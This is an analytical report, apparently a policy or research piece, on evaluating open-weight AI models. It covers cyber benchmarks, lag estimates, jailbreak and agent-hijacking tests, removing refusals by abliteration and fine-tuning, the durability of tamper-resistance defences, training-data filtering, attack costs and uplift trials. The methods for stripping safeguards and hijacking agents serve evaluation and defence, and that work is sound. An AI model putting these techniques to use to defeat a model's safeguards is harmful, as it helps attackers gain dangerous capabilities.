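| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploits) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
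| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The joint test with UK AISI later gave GLM-5.2 a slightly higher ExploitBench score of 24%.

The cyber benchmarks show a much larger gap between these models than the science and mathematics benchmarks, which have become too easy to tell them apart. All five models score above 90% on both science and mathematics, but Mythos Preview captured more than twice as many ExploitBench flags as GLM-5.2. Someone who looked only at the science and mathematics scores would wrongly conclude that open-weight models had caught up.

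GLM-5.2 was about 4 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one software benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, and 18 points behind on the other, PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified uses public problems from real software projects. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so no developer can have trained on its tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified and 60% on PortBench in an earlier evaluation. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

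Contamination could explain part of this pattern, but the scores are not proof of it because the benchmarks test different skills. SWE-Bench Verified measures how well a model repairs existing code, while PortBench measures how well it rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 may just be worse at rewriting programs than at repairing them.

### Refusals and hijacked agents

CAISI also tested how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 by prompting alone. For these tests, it left the closed-weight models' filters on, as they are for the public, and ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as it would run on a user's own machine.

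In one test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests, such as for help with sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require working exploits but don't state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to respond more to a request's wording than to what the finished work could do.

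GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. The test measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct. It cannot show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" on misuse, because they measure only what people can get through prompting. Anyone who hosts the model can go further, for example with abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its model-level safeguards removed.

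Agent hijacking is a different danger because its victim is the person using the model. An attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, and the agent follows them instead of its user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks in a simulated office, choosing the best one for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps searching for better attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed-weight models did.

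That result is clearly better than those in CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, which tested three DeepSeek models against four American models on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison shows that open-weight models don't have to be easy to hijack, but it doesn't show that Z.ai improved its own models, because the earlier figures come from a different developer's.

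### Combining benchmarks on one scale

An average of several benchmark scores is hard to interpret, because ten points on an easy benchmark may mean less than ten on a hard one. CAISI instead uses a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students' exam results. CAISI (2026) explains the method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

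pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI uses a statistical program to find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks.

The formula becomes simpler with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under this method the odds are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds on every task by the same amount. CAISI rescales capability so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

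new odds = old odds × 10^(points gained / 400)

A model that solves 20% of a set of equally difficult tasks has odds of success of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A gain of 400 points raises those odds to 2.5 and the success rate to 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%. The same gain would raise a model's success rate from 1% to about 9%, or from 90% to about 99%. The change in percentage points depends heavily on the model's initial success rate.

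Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their overall scores do not follow the formula exactly. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. A gap of 460 points implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any one task are 14 times as high. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds were only about four times as high. Puzzles that both models solve, or that neither can, bring the two percentages closer together.

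The method also assumes that one number can describe everything a model can do. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither ability. CAISI reduces this problem for security by fitting a separate scale to cyber tasks, but a score on that scale can still rest on little evidence. Kimi K3's cyber score came entirely from ExploitBench, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin of error than the other models.

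### How many months behind

Evaluators often convert such scores into a lag, the number of months since a closed-weight model first reached the open-weight model's level. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. In July, UK AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The estimates differ because the two bodies were measuring different things, not because the gap had halved.

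CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap was for a different leading model and covered five fields, including mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months. GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a gap of about four months. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its short cyber tasks, so the two bodies agree on this model's cyber ability.

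The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the choice of model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed-weight models from two months earlier. On CAISI's set, which included two non-public benchmarks, the gap was eight months. Developers have an interest in choosing tests that suit their models. CAISI isn't neutral either, since Lutnick presented its 2025 DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI did commit to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes selective reporting harder. But its weighting still affects the result, because each of the five fields counts equally. Abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did poorly, therefore counts as much as all the mathematics benchmarks combined.

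UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some suited to technical people with little security experience and others to specialists with more than ten years of it. The higher figure comes from a cyber range called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The institute cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

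How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged depended on the kind of test. It was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a frontier cyber model even then. The headline range of four to seven months therefore understates how far DeepSeek's model trailed on long attacks.

In a later estimate, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a general index and found open-weight models four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3. CAISI had ranked that model first among open-weight models for cyber ability in September, according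 to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported the shortest lag, using a general index from Artificial Analysis on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
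| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
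| UK AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last row measures the time from June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5, to November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about two months behind on a general index but five months behind at attacking simulated networks. A general index is therefore a poor substitute for testing the specific ability that worries people.

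Some of the remaining differences come from the end date of the count. Raschka's 64 days had become 93 by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch AI's cyber estimate appears to count up to October in the same way. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag would be four to five months if counted to GLM-5.3's release in August, or slightly more if counted to the later date when Z.ai published the weights. Mantell and Stewart add that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

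With that adjustment, the cyber estimates since July mostly fall between four and seven months, and several are close to four or five. They are a better guide for defenders' planning than CAISI's eight months. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and a narrower one by July 2026, but in December it found that the gap "has broadly held". Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

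The danger from open-weight models can rise quickly even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had measured. In July, the institute said it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jump. By December, an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, a later model than either. Open-weight models had become much more capable, though the lag was about the same as before.

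Lags are also measured from the day a closed-weight model becomes available, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that can use its private models to find and fix flaws may therefore have more time to prepare than the published lag, while a hospital that must wait for the public release does not get that extra time.

### Writing the method into a standard

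A standard could require evaluators to run the published weights on their own servers and to state the numerical precision and settings they used. If the aim is a worst-case estimate, they should use the most capable version that an attacker could run. When evaluators check their results against the developer's scores, they should include at least one long agent task, and developers would have to publish enough detail about such a task for others to repeat it.

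The most useful rule for budgets would be to keep raising the limit until the score stops improving, or to show how the score changes as the limit rises. In cyber tests, evaluators should report complete attacks separately from partial progress. Some of the tasks should be unpublished, and evaluators should commit to the full set before seeing any results.

Lag estimates also need a rule for dates. The clearest end point is the day the weights become public, because the developer then loses control of the model. The starting point should be the date of the first closed-weight model to reach the same level on the same ability. The estimate should also note whether that model was available to the public or only to selected partners. With both dates fixed, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the general index would remain 64 days no matter when someone looked it up.

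## Testing modified versions of the model

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai released it, so the scores are a lower bound on what the weights can do. To estimate their full capability, evaluators have to modify a copy and rerun the tests.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

Attackers modify a model either to stop it refusing requests it could already answer or to give it abilities it lacks, for example by training it on thousands of solved hacking exercises. Removing refusals takes few resources, and for popular models an attacker can often download an "uncensored" copy. Adding abilities takes specialist data, more computing power and people who know how to train a model without damaging it.

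Three scores on the same test can separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of further training. Suppose a model answers 5% of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly as released, 40% with its refusals removed, and 48% after further training on biology. Removing refusals added 35 points, and the extra training added 8. The 35-point gain is more worrying because almost any attacker can get it, while the last 8 points require the right data and skills. Reporting only a "worst-case" score of 48% would leave out that difference.

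### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI did both kinds of tampering on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its most effective training methods on a near-final copy of the model. One version almost never refused and kept its general ability. OpenAI trained two more to be as capable as possible, one in biology and the other in cybersecurity.

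OpenAI trained the biology version with a web browser on questions from public and internal collections, then tested it on four benchmarks. One covers practical knowledge that laboratory workers pick up but rarely write down. Another requires long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. The other two test whether the model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. For one of these, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote up procedures they had used themselves. These procedures are not available online, which reduces the chance that the model saw them in training.

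A released model's score can be misleading. On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused the questions, while the biology version scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Even targeted training did not bring the model up to the experts' level at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser.

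Researchers compared a version of gpt-oss altered for biology with a version of o3 that had no refusals. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three benchmarks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On these, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, but usually by a small margin.

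The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find. On professional-level puzzles, it scored below o3 and slightly above the released model, though that gain was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints from the testers. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from working poorly as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early.

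OpenAI also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could tolerate that many failures when searching public code on a private machine, but probably not on a live network.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, although Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology. The study probably overstates the model's marginal risk, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models. But a real attacker with the same budget might have got further, because OpenAI used small training sets and basic tools, and did not try to put back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

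### What later models have done to the comparison

OpenAI's ceiling, o3, is now out of date. By spring 2026, CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with o3's successor, GPT-5. No model in OpenAI's tests could get through a simulated network unaided, whereas Kimi K3 has since completed The Last Ones, a different network, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who showed in late 2026 that a fine-tuned model fell short of o3 would have shown very little about its safety.

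The finding that extra training barely helped with hacking may not apply to newer models either. It came from tests on gpt-oss, which failed at basic agent work. The open-weight models of 2026 can sustain an attack for dozens of steps, so training on specialist material might help them more than it helped gpt-oss. Testing this would require a new round of malicious fine-tuning. The recent cyber scores also don't measure what an altered GLM-5.3 could do in biology.

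Few developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues checked ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only gpt-oss came with such tests, and none of the developers mentioned training meant to resist tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) also found no sign in public disclosures that developers were testing comprehensively after removing safeguards. Developers may have done work that they didn't report.

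### Why prompting is a weak substitute

Evaluators who don't want to alter a model can try jailbreaks instead. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much evaluators miss this way. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", or training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They saved copies at several stages and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

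The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows accuracy and a conversational quality score from 0 to 1 for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
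|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

With Representation Rerouting, the best prompt raised the score by just two points, while tampering raised it by 40. An evaluator who used only prompts would therefore have wrongly concluded that the method had removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning attacks undid every method that left the model useful, using no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

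TAR held out best, but the last column shows that it had badly damaged the model. Che and colleagues allow for this with an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means the model has dropped to guessing on the hazardous questions and lost no general ability. Representation Rerouting lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, which gives 0.09. Such a large loss of general ability makes a model hard to misuse, but it also leaves people little reason to download it.

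Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When UK AISI staff tried attacks that the rest of the team had not seen, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 models. Tampering tests are therefore useful for closed-weight models too, as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might get a model to do. All 65 were versions of one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

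### Durability claims that did not survive a second look

Developers want safeguards that stay in place when someone retrains the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand rigorous attack. Another team made a similar claim for its method, RepNoise. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) tested both claims using the models the two teams published.

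In the original tests of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues fed training examples to the model in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. They reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues first shuffled the order and ran each attack five times. The best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The published results were within the range of the new ones, so they had not been misreported, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

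Other small choices also changed the results. Both defences became easier to break when Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program. An early version of TAR had knowledge that the standard question format failed to reveal. It scored near 25% with that format, but over 45% when the testers worded the prompt in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

Fine-tuning on harmless data provided the strongest evidence that RepNoise left in the model the information it was supposed to remove. Just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful requests, even though they contained nothing dangerous for it to learn. Evaluators can use the same test, which needs little data, to check any claim that information has been removed from a model.

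Tamirisa and colleagues tested the TAR safeguard against 28 "adversaries" and reported the mean result, which made TAR look stronger than it was. Twenty of the adversaries were the same kind of attack on the same data with different settings. The mean is also misleading because an attacker needs only one attack that works, even if the safeguard holds against the other 27.

Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers usually break the best ones within several hundred training steps. Qi and colleagues suggest limiting claims about defences as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

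### A shared benchmark for tampering

Until recently each research team chose its own attacks and measurements, which made defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put attacks, defences and scoring into one public toolkit and tested 21 open-weight models with it. The nine attacks ranged from training on plainly harmful examples to ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. The study tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, since an attack that fails with one combination may work with another.

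The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search for the most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, produced a copy whose score on that test had fallen from 59% to 18%. That copy agreed to everything but was probably too damaged to be much help.

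Even with the limit on lost ability, the worst attack raised the score of each of the 21 models above 0.74, including the five that already had special defences. Most of the 21 were small, but size offered no protection in a shorter trial, where one attack raised the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weaker attacker. In one test, the researchers limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, as might happen if someone fine-tuned a model on a carelessly collected dataset. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this case, the attacked model's harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. The full-strength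 attack still defeated Booster. Booster may therefore be worth using against accidents, but it would be false to claim that it "resists tampering" without specifying how much.

*TamperBench* measures the removal of refusals. A high score means that the model gives convincing answers to harmful requests, but doesn't show that the answers are correct or that the attacker has given the model any new ability. *TamperBench* also leaves out models whose developers tried to keep them from acquiring dangerous knowledge. Casper co-authored both this study and the one by Che and colleagues, so the two are less independent than they look. However, Qi's team at Princeton and Google reached much the same view of current defences.

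### Filtering dangerous material from training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8–9% of the documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training, and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

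A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so it can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. To make the test more reliable, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

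The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier defences had. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid a defence that the team had applied after training. Filtering seems to keep the knowledge out of the model, while most defences applied after training only suppress it.

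An attacker can easily supply the missing knowledge in documents. The filtered models answered questions well when the team gave them a research abstract containing the answer. Circuit-breaking, a defence applied after training, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. An attacker who already has the right paper needs less help from a model, though understanding and applying the paper may still be the hard part.

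OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed-weight model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After removing both models' refusals, they found no substantial difference in biology. The remaining biology data may have been enough for gpt-oss to learn from. Casper and colleagues interpret the conflicting studies as a sign that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and that the details of the filter matter a lot.

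Filtering training data may never work well for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues think it can remove knowledge of specific facts but not tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost any data. Filtering is also difficult for cybersecurity, because a model must be able to recognise software flaws to repair them, and the same knowledge helps it exploit them.

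The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak compared with commercial models, and a stronger model might work out the missing facts from harmless biology. The results also do not apply directly to specialised biology models, which are trained on genetic sequences instead of text. To test a filter on such a model, evaluators would have to fine-tune the model on the missing sequences and measure whether it could then predict or design them, which a multiple-choice test cannot show.

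### What 300 million tokens costs an attacker

"Resistant to 300 million tokens" sounds impressive until someone prices it. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token: two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the models in *Deep Ignorance* the total is

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

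A modern AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, the attack takes about 31,000 seconds, a little under nine hours, on one chip. At $3 an hour, renting the chip costs about $26.

The researchers' attacks took around 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the chip in the estimate above. The researchers ran four attacks and don't make clear whether the time covers one of them or all four. If it covers all four, each took 8.5 chip-hours, almost exactly as estimated. If it covers one, that attack cost about $100. Either way, an attack cost far less than the million dollars or more that OpenAI assumed its hypothetical attacker could spend. It also took about 1/1,800 of the computing needed to train the filtered model.

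O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They expect data to be the harder obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think a comparable collection could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. On those figures, the data costs hundreds of times as much as the computing. But an attacker who finds a suitable collection online pays nothing for it, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier data is.

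Steps are an even worse unit for measuring training than tokens. One step in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks processed about 33,000 tokens, but researchers can make a step many times larger or smaller. As a result, 10,000 steps in one study may be less training than 1,000 in another.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) puts the same point mathematically. It defines resistance as a "hitting time" τ, the number of training steps before the model's expected error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level ε:

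τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the expected error after t steps is at most ε

Here θ stands for the released weights and A for the attack protocol, which specifies the parameters the attacker may change, the training method and the sources of randomness. If no amount of training reaches ε, τ is infinite. The same weights can have a long hitting time under one protocol and a short one under another, so a figure for resistance can't be interpreted without the protocol. As the title indicates, removing information from a model doesn't establish resistance either. An attacker needs to know how quickly the model can relearn it.

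### A minimum protocol

A tampering test should start with the exact weights the developer plans to publish. It should report the three scores described earlier: as released, with refusals removed, and after training for the dangerous task. The altered versions should get the same tools, time and number of attempts as the released one. People other than the safeguard's inventors should run at least some of the attacks, because outside testers have often overturned the inventors' results.

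Evaluators should set the attacker's budget in money and convert it into an amount of computation. The table shows this conversion for three budgets, at the price and speed assumed above. The larger model has 100 billion parameters, all used for every token.

| Computing budget | Chip-hours | Tokens, 6.9 billion parameters | Tokens, 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 33 | 1.2 billion | 80 million |
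| $10,000 | 3,300 | 120 billion | 8 billion |
| $1 million | 330,000 | 12 trillion | 800 billion |

The smallest budget is almost four times the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. These figures hold only for plain fine-tuning. OpenAI's method costs more per token because the model must produce many attempts at each task. Evaluators should state separately what they spent on data and how many hours of skilled work the attack took, because data and labor can easily cost more than computing. A test for a lone amateur might allow $100 and public data, while one for a professional group might allow $1 million and several months of expert time.

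Each budget should cover at least three types of attack: fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and a change to the model's internal workings that involves no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests limited to fine-tuning are incomplete, since people who host a model can manipulate its internal representations with far fewer resources. If the developer relies on filtered data, evaluators should also give the model relevant documents, both with and without fine-tuning. They probably don't need dozens of variants. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, so testing a few different kinds of attack should reveal more than testing 20 versions of one.

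Evaluators should also fix how much they tune each attack's settings. *TamperBench*'s 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack are a reasonable starting point for small models. For a very large model, 40 full training runs may be too expensive, and evaluators could look for good settings on short runs before doing a few long ones. They should report how many settings they tried. They should also discard modified versions that have lost more than, say, 10% of their general ability. But they should still report what happens when that limit is relaxed, because an attacker who wants help with only one task may not care about the model's other abilities.

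Evaluators should then repeat the best settings with different random seeds. If an attack works in one run out of five on average, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, five runs have a 33% chance (0.8⁵), and ten have an 11% chance. Five runs are therefore a bare minimum. The main result should be the most successful run, reported with the full range, because an attacker will keep only the best copy of the model.

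Evaluators can combine all of this in one curve showing the highest dangerous capability reached at or below each total cost to the attacker. For most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested, the curve would rise steeply at very low cost. A good filter should keep it flat up to a higher cost. Decision-makers can read off the cost at which the model crosses a danger threshold and compare it with the cost of getting the same ability from an open-weight model that is already available. This comparison is fair only if evaluators run the same attacks on the rival models, and the lack of such tests was the main gap in OpenAI's comparison. The curve should stop at the largest budget tested, because a flat line up to $10,000 doesn't rule out danger at $1 million. Evaluators would need human trials to establish whether the capability at any point on the curve would help a real person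 do harm.

Evaluators who do this testing create the same kind of dangerous model they warn about, so a standard also needs rules on what they publish. OpenAI described its methods only in outline and kept the altered weights private. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models, which were weaker than others already available, but not the documents they filtered out. Hossain and colleagues published working attack tools so that others could repeat their tests. This also saves attackers some effort, although the methods were already public.

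A sensible default is to publish the budgets, types of attack, number of trials, scores and range of results, and to withhold altered weights, hazardous training data and the exact settings that worked. Evaluators could give the withheld material to a government testing body that can check the results securely. They should destroy altered copies of the model that nobody needs for checking, because a leaked copy would be as hard to recall as any other open-weight model.

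## Measuring how much a model helps people do harm

Even a thorough tampering test measures only what the model can do. Whether a person could cause harm with its help also depends on the person, who has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the steps the model cannot. Benchmarks leave most of this out, because experts write the questions in precise technical language and the model answers them directly. A novice whose cell cultures keep dying may not know which details to mention, or may follow bad advice because it sounds right.

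An uplift study tests the person and the model together. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Everyone gets the same task, a safe stand-in for the harmful one, and the researchers compare the two groups' success rates. Random assignment tends to balance the groups on skill, motivation and other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

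Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a doubling. When few people succeed, the ratio sounds much more alarming than the difference, so readers need both.

### Choosing the people, tasks and controls

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, most of which were randomised controlled trials (RCTs). Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they rely on substitutes such as students and professionals, whose motives differ from a criminal's. Participants' skill with AI also matters. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

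A stand-in task has to require the same skills as the harmful act without producing anything dangerous. In biology, participants might make a harmless virus, and in cybersecurity they might attack a simulated network. Researchers also have to narrow the task to make a study feasible, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on routes nobody studied.

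It is hard to keep the control group in an uplift study from using AI, because participants may have a chatbot on their phones. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops and block AI sites on the network. Some also offer an amnesty at the end so that participants who broke the rules will admit it. The researchers can then exclude those participants' data, though this can unbalance the groups.

Participants also know whether they have the model, and their expectations of it may affect how they work. Researchers can at least avoid telling the people who score the results which group each participant was in.

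### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory biology with AI, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, 76 participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

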